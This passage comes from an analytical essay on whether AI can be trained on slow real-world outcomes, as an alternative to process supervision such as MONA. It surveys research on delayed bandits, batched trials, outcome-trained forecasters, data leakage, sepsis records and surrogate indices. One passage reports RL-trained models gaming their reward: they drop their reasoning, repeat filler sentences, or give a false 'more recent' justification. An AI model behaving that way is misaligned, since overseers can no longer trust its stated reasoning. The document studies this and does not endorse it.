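where $G^*$ is the largest total number of outstanding results and $f(n)$ is the bound without delay. If $f(n)=\sqrt{n}$, then with 10,000 choices and 99 outstanding results the bound rises from 100 to 1,000. With random draws and two options that differ by 0.1, the same delay would add at most 9.9.

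Joulani and colleagues couldn't prove that the adversarial bound was the best possible for bandits. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ for $K$ options, $T$ choices and a delay of $d$ choices, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, this is about 1,005, so the delay still makes the rate roughly ten times larger.

Similar results hold when each case involves several decisions. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) found that if losses are random, regret, the total extra loss compared with the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the sum of the number of cases and their total delay. If each result arrives 99 cases late, the average regret per case still shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

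### A few large rounds can be enough

A learner with a long delay may have to make thousands of choices at once and then wait for all the results. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied this situation because clinical trials work in the same way. They asked how much regret a learner must accept if it can look at results only between a few batches. With two options, $T$ cases and $M$ batches, the worst-case regret is of order

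$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and no other method with $M$ batches can do substantially better. For 10,000 patients, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Batches | Regret grows as | Value for 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 |
| 3 | $T^{4/7}$ | 193 |
| 4 | $T^{8/15}$ | 136 |
| 5 | $T^{16/31}$ | 116 |
| One per patient | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 |

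The last batch is the one in which doctors use what they have learned, so the ten-year cancer programme and the general use of the treatment that follows count together as three batches. Updating after every patient would only about halve the regret.

The method behind these figures gives each treatment to half the patients in every batch except the last. If a statistical test after any of these batches shows that one treatment is better, all remaining patients receive it. Otherwise, the last batch receives whichever treatment has the better average. The batches have to grow quickly. With three batches, the first covers roughly 200 of the 10,000 patients and the second ends at around patient 2,700. Equal batches do much worse because too many patients receive the inferior treatment before anyone looks at the results.

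Perchet and colleagues give the example of a trial that checks for sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. Their batches would take 1.5 years, whereas a standard algorithm could need 56 batches and 28 years. The standard algorithm usually had lower regret in their simulations, but with normally distributed outcomes and 10,000 to 40,000 cases, five batches had lower regret than its roughly 50. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the theory to any number of options. The number of batches needed for near-optimal worst-case regret still grows only as $\log\log T$, where $T$ is the number of cases, so about four batches are enough for ten thousand to a million cases.

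A language model chooses among far more options than two treatments, so it might need more rounds. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested this at Meta with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). A copy of the model wrote the practice answers, and they varied how often that copy received the latest weights. Before training, the model got 47.4% of a set of math problems right. When the copy wrote all the answers before training began, which amounts to a single round, the model reached 53.7%. It reached 58.9% when the copy was refreshed after every 100 updates, and 58.7% when it was refreshed after every update.

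On open-ended requests, where a reward model supplied the scores, one round raised the model's win rate from 27.3% to 53.2%. Refreshing every 10 steps gave 81.6%, and constant refreshing gave 83.1%. In both settings, one round produced about half the improvement that constant refreshing did. This is a useful estimate of what a rival might get from a single large batch of real outcomes, though these tasks had quick and fairly clean rewards. The experiment doesn't show that two or three rounds would produce the rest. The open-ended training lasted 1,500 steps, so refreshing every 10 steps meant up to 150 rounds, and refreshing every 100 was too unstable to use.

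### Tasks that have to be explored in stages

A trial of two treatments can try both on the first day, but other tasks have later stages that a learner can reach only by doing well in the earlier ones. Suppose the bicycle adviser must also decide, after the launch, when to expand abroad, how to respond to a competitor and when to replace the bicycle model. If its first launches all fail within a year, they provide no information about expanding abroad, however many there are.

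*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) introduced a measure for this, the number of times a learner changes the policy with which it collects data. Ordinary RL algorithms change it hundreds to millions of times on standard benchmarks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, then asked how low the number could go. They considered tasks with $H$ steps in which rewards, and the chances of moving from one situation to another, depend linearly on $d$ features. If each round contains $N$ cases, then in the worst case a learner needs a number of rounds of at least the order of

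$$\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d (NH) \rceil}$$

The number of cases appears only inside a logarithm, so more data per round is a poor substitute for more rounds. For a task with 60 steps and 10 features, ignoring constants, the formula gives 10 rounds with 10,000 cases per round. Raising that to a million cases lowers the number of rounds to 7.5, so a hundred times as much data shortens the wait by only a quarter.

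Huang and colleagues describe an "information frontier" that each round of data collection can push forward by only a few steps. In their example, patients may refuse to continue a multi-stage medical treatment if an early stage doesn't work, which leaves researchers with too few cases to learn how to handle the next stage. The problem can disappear if the cases start from a wide range of situations, including ones that normally come late in the process. For instance, a company that already sells bicycles in ten countries can collect data on foreign markets in its first round.

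*Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that for some problems with $d$ features, the number of rounds needed to learn from a reasonable amount of data grows with $d$, though only as $\log\log d$. This is another reason not to assume that two rounds are enough.

### One result for many steps

A separate objection to outcome training is that it is hard to tell from a single result which of many steps caused it. If the bicycle loses money, the cause could be the price, the hinge or the choice of customers. Step-by-step judgements seem to help with this, and to help more as tasks get longer.

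Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that this advantage is smaller than it looks. They compared two datasets of finished cases, one with a reward for every step and the other with only the total. To learn from totals, their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed total in each case, and then trains on these estimates as if somebody had measured them. When it uses the estimates to predict how well a new policy would do, the error is at most of order

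$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $m$ is the number of finished cases, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The *coverage* term, $C$, is large if the new policy often takes actions that were rare in the data.

If estimates are badly wrong about individual steps, some of their totals will be wrong too, because many cases pass through the same situation after different beginnings and go on to different endings. Errors that cancel in one case will not cancel in all these combinations. The method can therefore learn from totals whenever the data cover individual situations well, even if they don't cover every complete sequence of steps. In this setting, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors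 in $H$.

Those factors can still matter a great deal when cases are scarce. Under this bound, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as many cases to keep the error constant. Jia and colleagues leave open whether better analysis could remove the extra factors. For learners that have to collect their own data, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that totals are usually almost as good as step rewards if the possible policies don't lead to too many different situations. But they also constructed an exception, a two-step problem in which the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of features if the learner sees only totals, but only roughly with the square of that number if it sees step rewards.

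These results concern not delay but *credit assignment*, which means working out which steps deserve credit for a result. $H$ counts steps, not years, so a ten-step exchange of emails and a ten-step drug programme have the same $H$, and $m$ counts only finished cases. The step rewards in this theory are true contributions to the final outcome, whereas an overseer's forecast of whether a step will help could be wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore weaken one argument for process supervision on long tasks, but a company with no finished launches has $m = 0$ and can't use their method.

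### How many outcomes does training use?

Recent experiments suggest roughly how many attempts developers need in practice. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026) describes RL on a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. Each stage of RL lasted 2,604 steps, and each step used 48 prompts with 16 responses to each. That comes to about 2.0 million attempts per stage, and an automatic verifier scored each one.

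Drug development, by comparison, produces few outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so collecting 2 million outcomes at one per approval would take 40,000 years. Counting twenty failed candidates for every success would reduce this to about 1,900 years. But the comparison depends on what counts as a case. A system that designs drugs gets one outcome per drug, while a system that chooses between existing drugs gets one per patient, and there are millions of patients.

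Training can also work with far fewer than two million attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics for 460 steps of 1,024 attempts each. Its training accuracy rose from 7.1% to 41.3% in the first 50 steps, or about 51,000 attempts, and levelled off after about 150 steps. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports using 640,000 attempts to train a model to use tools. *RLPE* (2026) used only 12,800 to train a model to write prompts for another model. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) used even fewer. Its robot planner made 384 attempts per round, with its weights fixed during each round, and the reported version came from round six.

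If every round had to wait six years for its results, these runs would take:

| Run | Attempts per round | Rounds | Total attempts | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | 768 | 2,604 | 2.0 million | 15,624 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 1,280 | 500 | 640,000 | 3,000 |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 1,024 | 460 | 471,000 | 2,760 |
| *RLPE* | 256 | 50 | 12,800 | 300 |
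| *AgenticRoboRL* | 384 | 6 | 2,304 | 36 |

Nobody designed these runs to save rounds, and the batch results suggest that most of them could have used far fewer. The total number of attempts is harder to reduce. These models also had much less noisy rewards than a bicycle adviser would get from six-year profits, and unlike the adviser, they could try the same problem several times. The robot planner learned nothing from a starting situation unless its six attempts there earned different rewards. A company can't launch the same bicycle six times in the same market to compare plans. Some RL algorithms can learn from one attempt at each problem, but they have to estimate how well an average attempt would have done.

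### Consumer credit is slow but plentiful

Lending shows that slow outcomes can still be useful for training. Car loans commonly run for five or six years and American mortgages for thirty, but lenders have fitted statistical models to repayment records since the 1950s and use them to decide whom to lend to.

Lenders can do this because loans are numerous and every payment is recorded. Suppose 4% of one kind of borrower default and 5% of another. By the rule above, a lender needs about 3,400 loans of each kind to tell them apart, and a large lender makes that many within days. The decision is also simple, because the lender only approves or refuses the loan and doesn't need a first stage to succeed before it can learn about a second. A few rounds are therefore enough, as in Perchet and colleagues' trials. However, a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

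Many credit scoring models predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within about two years. This is a surrogate for the eventual loss on the loan, so credit scoring is an imperfect example of training on final outcomes. But lenders also have complete histories of older loans, so they can check how well early arrears predict that loss, and the delay doesn't prevent them from training on the loss directly.

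Lending also illustrates what happens when the world changes. Many American mortgage models before 2007 relied on data from years of rising house prices, and they badly underestimated defaults when prices fell. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, describe the extreme case. If conditions change abruptly every $D$ steps and results also take $D$ steps to arrive, every result is obsolete by the time the learner sees it. The learner suffers a regret of about $D$ after each of the $T/D$ changes, which adds up to

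$$D \times \frac{T}{D} = T$$

so the loss grows as fast as the number of choices, and the learner never improves. More cases don't help, because they all describe the old conditions.

### When outcome training becomes infeasible

A rough estimate of the time that outcome training takes is

$$\text{years} \approx \frac{n}{r} + M D$$

where $n$ is now the total number of cases needed, $r$ is the number that the developer can start each year, and $M$ is the number of successive rounds. Noise raises $n$, and a task with many dependent stages raises $M$. For the bicycle company, suppose it can launch five models a year. The third row below is the 60-step task from Huang and colleagues' formula, for a developer who can somehow start 10,000 businesses a year.

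| Task | Cases needed | Cases per year | Rounds | Delay in years | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two pricing rules for bicycles | 400 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Compare two kinds of borrower | 6,800 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 | about 5 |
| Learn to run a business through 60 dependent steps | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 6 | 70 |

The bicycle company can't train on final outcomes, mainly because it launches too few bicycles. The delay accounts for only 6 of the 86 years it would need, so it would still need 80 if profits arrived immediately. In the 60-step business, by contrast, waiting accounts for 60 of the 70 years. The lender can train on real outcomes after five years, as long as borrowers still behave in much the same way.

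Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it refers to delay alone. A long delay makes outcome training infeasible when there are too few cases to average out the noise, the task needs many successive rounds, or conditions change before the results arrive. If none of these holds, a rival can still train on final outcomes, and the delay does little or nothing to reduce the performance lost by using process supervision.

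In practice, delay and scarcity often occur together. A product that takes six years to pay off usually ties up money and staff for much of that time, so few companies can afford to run hundreds of them as experiments. The estimates above assume that a developer starts collecting cases today, but the lender's oldest loans have already ended.

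## Can records of past outcomes replace the wait?

A lender can study loans that ended years ago instead of making new ones and waiting. Similarly, a developer of language models can take a question from the past, hide everything that happened afterwards from the model, and reward it for predicting the answer, which is already known. Several groups have trained good forecasters this way since 2025. But most of their questions resolved within weeks or months, and a model that can predict results has not necessarily learned which actions lead to good results.

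### Training on questions with known answers

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They chose a cut-off date between July 2024 and January 2025, and used only events that resolved after the model's original training text ended.
2. They froze a collection of news articles at the cut-off, generated a question from it about a later event, and showed the model only information published by that date.
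3. A separate language model with access to later news determined what had happened. They discarded questions that it couldn't settle with confidence.
4. The model in training reasoned about each question four times, ending each attempt with a probability.
5. They scored the four probabilities against the outcome and subtracted the average score. The update then made the model more likely to reason as it had in the attempts that beat the average.

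The scores come from a *proper scoring rule*, which on average gives the best score to a forecast that equals the true probability. *Future-as-Label* used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Most similar work trains on the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

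Suppose the question, asked as of March 2019, is whether a new folding bicycle will still be on sale two years later. It is, and the model's four forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement on the average of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | +0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | +0.26 |

The update favours the reasoning that led to 0.8. A forecast of 1.0 would have scored better on this question, but always answering 1.0 would do worse over many questions. If 70% of such bicycles last two years, always answering 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while always answering 1.0 gives 0.30.

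DeepSeek's algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is harmful here. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 90%. Small differences between forecasts affect the Brier score nine times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so one surprise balances nine expected results. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in scale, so the model gets nine pushes towards certainty for every push away from it, all about equally strong. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% when training included the division, compared with 7.9% when it didn't.

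In the same experiments, the model saw each question only once, in date order. On a second pass, it could have scored well by remembering the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out a drawback of date order that matters for slow outcomes. By the time the model reaches a question, it has learned about all the earlier events, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

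### How good the forecasters are

Training improved the *Future-as-Label* model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A model seven times larger without this training scored 0.211. Such improvements seem to come from the outcomes themselves. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), models trained on real outcomes were 7–10% more accurate than models trained on randomly assigned ones.

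Prediction markets are a harder test. On Polymarket, people bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's forecast. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 real and 100,000 synthetic questions. It scored 0.190 on new questions, where lower is better. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202, but the market did clearly better than both, at 0.151.

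Later systems learn to gather their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web during training on 2,113 Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, at 0.256. Both would have done slightly better by always answering 50%, and the market scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by excluding those on which the crowd was nearly certain, and they hid the market price from the models.

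Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, got more training from a small archive by asking about each event on several dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training on these tasks improved their model from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score that covers several possible answers. With one date per event, it reached 0.668. The model too scored worse than the crowd, as did the larger models they tested.

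AI systems have done better against individual people. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that the best systems now rival the top humans in the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament. In autumn 2025, Mantic's entry beat the community forecast and most of the professional forecasters. It used a general-purpose language model with no training on past questions, so a rival may get much of this skill without building an archive.

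Mantic then trained an open model on about 10,000 past questions. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. The training questions ran until December 2025, but the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, so the training data could have contained hints about the answers.

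### Predicting which research will work

Forecasts about research are closer to the decisions a developer in a slow field would want help with. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had performed better in experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cut-off.

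They also recruited 25 researchers and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs in their own area. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the fine-tuned system was right on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. Each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair. On 35 unpublished ideas, which the model could not have read about, it was 63.6% accurate. In neuroscience, The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports a similar advantage for language models, which were 81.4% accurate, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts.

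Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached comparable accuracy with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which idea in each pair performed better. The model got credit only if it chose the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

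The ideas in that test set were different from those in the training set but came from the same years. The same model scored only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5, on newer work from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. A predictor trained on one field's records might therefore help little in another.

Mule and colleagues also used RL to train versions that explain their choices, which reached about 71%. Rewarding correct predictions didn't guarantee sensible reasoning. One version stopped giving reasons, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another gave "more recent" as its reason for choosing an idea, although the descriptions contained no dates.

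### Six-year questions are harder to hide

Few of these forecasts are long-range. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days to several weeks, and Afifi and colleagues' questions resolved within 7 to 90 days. All of Ye and colleagues' training forecasts fell within a seven-month period. The research predictions concern experiments that were already published, not what a line of research led to ten years later.

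The short time spans result partly from the method. *OpenForecaster*, a post about another trained forecaster, explains that waiting for new events would make feedback too slow, so developers use events that occurred after a model's training text ended. If that text ended a year ago, the archive contains a year of events that the text doesn't cover. A developer could still ask the model about a bicycle launched six years ago whose final profit came in last month. But the training text would cover the first five years, including whether cycling became more popular and which competitors failed, so the model would be forecasting only one year ahead.

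A model whose training text ended six years ago would solve this problem, and *TEMPO* (2026) mentions training models only on text from before a chosen date as one existing remedy. But such a model would know less and probably reason less well. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that its weaker reasoning and older knowledge both limited the gain.

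Even a little leaked information can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that moves the forecast part of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. If it moves a fraction $w$ of the way, the remaining error is $1-w$ times as large, and the Brier score falls by a fraction

$$1-(1-w)^2$$

A model that remembers enough to move its forecast halfway to the correct answer gets 75% of the benefit of knowing that answer. During training, this rewards the model for recalling the past rather than learning to forecast. Developers can't detect the problem just by checking whether a model does better on older questions, because models legitimately know more about the period just after their training text ends. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models did better on older questions even when none of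 the models could have seen the answers.

Search engines are another source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for evidence on 393 past questions, limiting results to pages published before a given date. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a missile database that was first published in 2017 but updated until 2023. On 93 questions with leaks of this kind, a model scored 0.108 using the most revealing pages and 0.242 using only clean ones (lower is better). About 46% of pages contained later information when the cut-off was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, and archives of slow outcomes have to go back further than 2021.

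The fact that a question has already been settled can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a developer already has the answer in 2025, it must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, a company that collects final profits for bicycles launched in the past four years will have them only for models it withdrew early, most of them failures. To avoid this, it has to use launches old enough that even the longest-selling models have left the shops, which makes the archive smaller and more out of date.

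Private records are less exposed to some of these leaks. The profit on a bicycle may never have appeared on a web page, although the training data of a model asked to forecast 2020 sales from a 2019 launch plan would still show that the pandemic made cycling more popular. A single company's bigger problem is probably that it has too few cases. A company with twenty finished launches can't generate more, while developers of general forecasters can generate thousands of questions from the news. Even so, *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on such questions made models worse until the researchers selected them carefully.

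### A record shows only what people tried

The model's forecast doesn't affect the event, so a developer can score all four of its answers against a single outcome. Most decisions do affect the outcome. Suppose the bicycle adviser instead proposes four prices, including 1,900 euros, for a bicycle that actually went on sale at 2,400 euros. The record contains the profit at 2,400 euros, but nobody knows what the profit would have been at 1,900.

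The developer could look at similar bicycles that sold for 1,900 euros, but their makers may have set a low price because they expected weak demand. Low prices would then coincide with low profits even if cutting the price always raised profits. This is *confounding*, which occurs when something that influences the decision also influences the result.

Researchers have studied the problem in detail for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. Hospitals have records of many thousands of such cases, including who died. Suppose that a high dose reduces the death rate by ten percentage points for every kind of patient, and that doctors mostly give it to the sickest:

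| Patients | Deaths with a high dose | Deaths with a low dose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 100 mild cases | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All 200 | 33 of 100 (33%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

In the combined figures, the high dose appears to increase deaths. A system that has a record of how severe each case was can compare equally ill patients and estimate the dose's effect correctly. But if a doctor gave the high dose because the patient looked grey and confused, and nobody wrote that down, the system can't correct for it.

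The best-known attempt to learn treatment from such records is the AI Clinician (Komorowski et al., 2018), which used RL to learn doses of fluids and vasopressors from intensive-care data. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors' doses matched its recommendations. That is encouraging, but the same pattern could appear if doctors depart from standard doses mainly when a patient isn't responding.

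Testing a policy on records that other people's decisions produced is *off-policy evaluation*. One common method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}$$

Here $G_i$ is the outcome for patient $i$, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. The fraction compares how likely the new policy is to choose the treatment $a_{it}$ that the patient received at step $t$, given the recorded condition $s_{it}$, with how likely the doctors were to choose it. The weight $w_i$ is the product of these fractions over all the steps, and $\hat V$ is the estimated average outcome under the new policy.

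If the new policy always chooses a dose that doctors choose 20% of the time, a patient who received that dose gets a weight of 5, and everyone else gets zero. If this happens at ten steps in a row, only about one patient in ten million will have received the whole recommended course. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* used the records of 2,531 patients to evaluate a policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. So few of them had received treatment like the new policy's that the evaluation carried about as much information as 3 patients would.

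The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) summarizes an influential critique by Gottesman and colleagues, who used sepsis as their main example. They argued that unrecorded causes, noisy weights and a poor description of the patient's condition can each make the estimate misleading. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* objects that a policy of never treating critical patients would score very well. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so those who died after treatment get weights close to zero and their deaths barely count in the estimate.

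Researchers can use a simulator to check the estimate for a doubtful policy that would be unsafe to try on patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which off-policy evaluation gave a sepsis policy a favourable estimate, but the policy then performed poorly on simulated patients.

More recent studies use larger datasets, but unrecorded causes remain a problem. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses OVISS, a 2025 study that used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start one vasopressor. The model's timing was projected to reduce the odds of death by 19%. By a standard calculation, an unrecorded factor could account for that entire effect if it made both the recommended timing and survival about 1.46 times as likely. A doctor's impression of how a patient is doing could plausibly be such a factor. *Optimization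 of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, published in August 2026, accordingly presents its learned policy as a source of hypotheses for clinical trials rather than a rule for treatment.

Sepsis outcomes arrive within days or months, so these difficulties don't come from delay, and older records wouldn't remove them. Random variation in past decisions would help. If a company had set some of its past prices by lottery, it would know the probability of each price, and hidden judgements about demand couldn't have influenced those prices. Some methods can also calculate how wrong an estimate could be, given a limit on the strength of hidden causes. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) does this for sepsis. Records are most useful for choosing among actions that people have often taken in similar situations.

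Records are much less useful for finding unusual strategies like AlphaGo's move 37. If no bicycle company has ever consulted thirty couriers about hinges, the records can't show what happens when one does. A rival that learns from records gets real outcomes but can't experiment, so it loses much of the advantage that people expected outcome-based RL to have.

### Both sides can use the predictor

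Premise 3, that a rival in a slow field has to train on a proxy, still holds for an agent that proposes new actions, but the proxy can be better than a manager's opinion or a general rubric. A rival could train a predictor on thousands of real outcomes, then reward its agent for plans that the predictor rates highly. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system this way to improve models that generate research ideas. The agent's reward would be a forecast based on the outcomes of other people's plans, and the results of its own plans would not enter its training.

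An overseer can consult the same predictor before deciding how much to approve a step. MONA allows this because the forecast comes before anyone takes the step. Since old records can improve the process-supervised system too, they may improve the proxy used in outcome-based training without increasing the performance lost to process supervision as much.

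## Can short-term measures or simulations stand in for the real outcome?

If old records don't cover consulting couriers, the bicycle company could let its adviser consult them, launch the bicycle and measure its earnings a year later. Those first-year earnings reflect the system's own actions, so a rival that trains on them can still discover things nobody has tried. Under MONA, they could not be used to reward the earlier decision to talk to couriers. The company could also simulate the six years, which is faster still, and an overseer can run the same kind of simulation before approving a step. Either substitute is useful to a rival only if it tracks the final outcome and keeps tracking it after a system has been trained to score well on the substitute.

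### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Cancer researchers often use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet:

$$Y \perp A \mid S, X$$

Here $Y$ is the final outcome, $A$ is the action or treatment, $S$ is the surrogate, and $X$ is what researchers knew about the case beforehand. The formula means that once $S$ and $X$ are known, $A$ provides no further information about $Y$. For example, two similar patients whose tumours are the same size after a year must have the same chance of survival, whichever drug they took. A drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart fails this condition.

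A single measure rarely meets it. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings partly through social skills that test scores miss. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. They need two sets of data. One is historical and contains early and late outcomes, but needn't record who received the treatment. The other is an experiment that has run only long enough to produce early outcomes. The historical data supply the *surrogate index*, which is the average late outcome among people with given early results and background:

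$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

The researchers then calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. If people were assigned to the two groups at random, the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the groups' averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid A=1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid A=0\,]$$

Suppose a government wants to know how a job-training scheme affects earnings over nine years, but has only 18 months of results. In its historical data, the best prediction of a person's average quarterly earnings over nine years is $400, plus $1,000 times the share of the first six quarters they spent in work, plus 0.6 times their average earnings in those quarters. The experiment gives these results:

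| Group | Share of first six quarters in work | Average quarterly earnings so far | Predicted nine-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | 50% | $1,300 | $1,680 |
| No scheme | 40% | $1,000 | $1,400 |

The predicted effect is $280 a quarter. Of this, $100 comes from the higher employment rate and $180 from the higher earnings.

The method depends on three assumptions. Treatment must be *unconfounded*, which random assignment ensures. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, which fails if the scheme teaches a skill that starts to help only in year five. *Comparability* means that people with the same early results and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in both datasets. A World Bank blog gives the example of running a training experiment in Guatemala and predicting its long-term effect from Mexican social security records, where comparability would be doubtful.

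Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets alone. To check them, a developer has to wait for late outcomes from at least one experiment. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data cannot bound the estimate's error when surrogacy or comparability fails.

Athey and colleagues had such late outcomes from a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial had placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. The researchers fitted the index to 13,725 people from three other places and then tried to recover Riverside's nine-year effect from the first few quarters. The true effect on average quarterly earnings was $249. The table compares the index with a simpler estimate, the average effect on earnings so far:

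| Quarters of results | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | $261 | $155 |
| 6 | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | $354 | $249 |
| 24 | $322 | $241 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within $10 of the true figure, seven and a half years before the nine-year results were available. It put the rise in employment at 6.1 percentage points, compared with a true rise of 6.4 and a simple estimate of 11.7. The places might easily not have been comparable, because Riverside urged people to take any job while the others put more effort into training. However, this tested the index on only one programme, and a government without the nine-year results would not have known that six quarters were enough and one was too few. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme.

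The index also cut the standard error of the employment estimate by 35%, about as much as running the experiment with 2.4 times as many people would. Surrogates can therefore help when cases are scarce as well as when outcomes are slow, but the help is limited. The bicycle company needed 400 launches to compare two pricing rules, or 80 years at five launches a year. With the same gain in precision, it would still need about 170 launches, or 34 years. It would also need records of many finished launches to fit the index.

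### Choosing discounts at The Boston Globe

Training a system requires more than estimating the effect of one programme, because the system has to choose among actions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers The Boston Globe should offer a discount, with the aim of maximising the newspaper's revenue over three years.

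In August 2018, researchers ran an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers. They randomly selected 806, giving better odds to people who seemed likely to cancel, and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The surrogates were each subscriber's revenue over the next six months and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website. A model fitted to earlier subscribers used these to predict three-year revenue. The researchers used the predictions to learn a policy, a rule for deciding who should get a discount.

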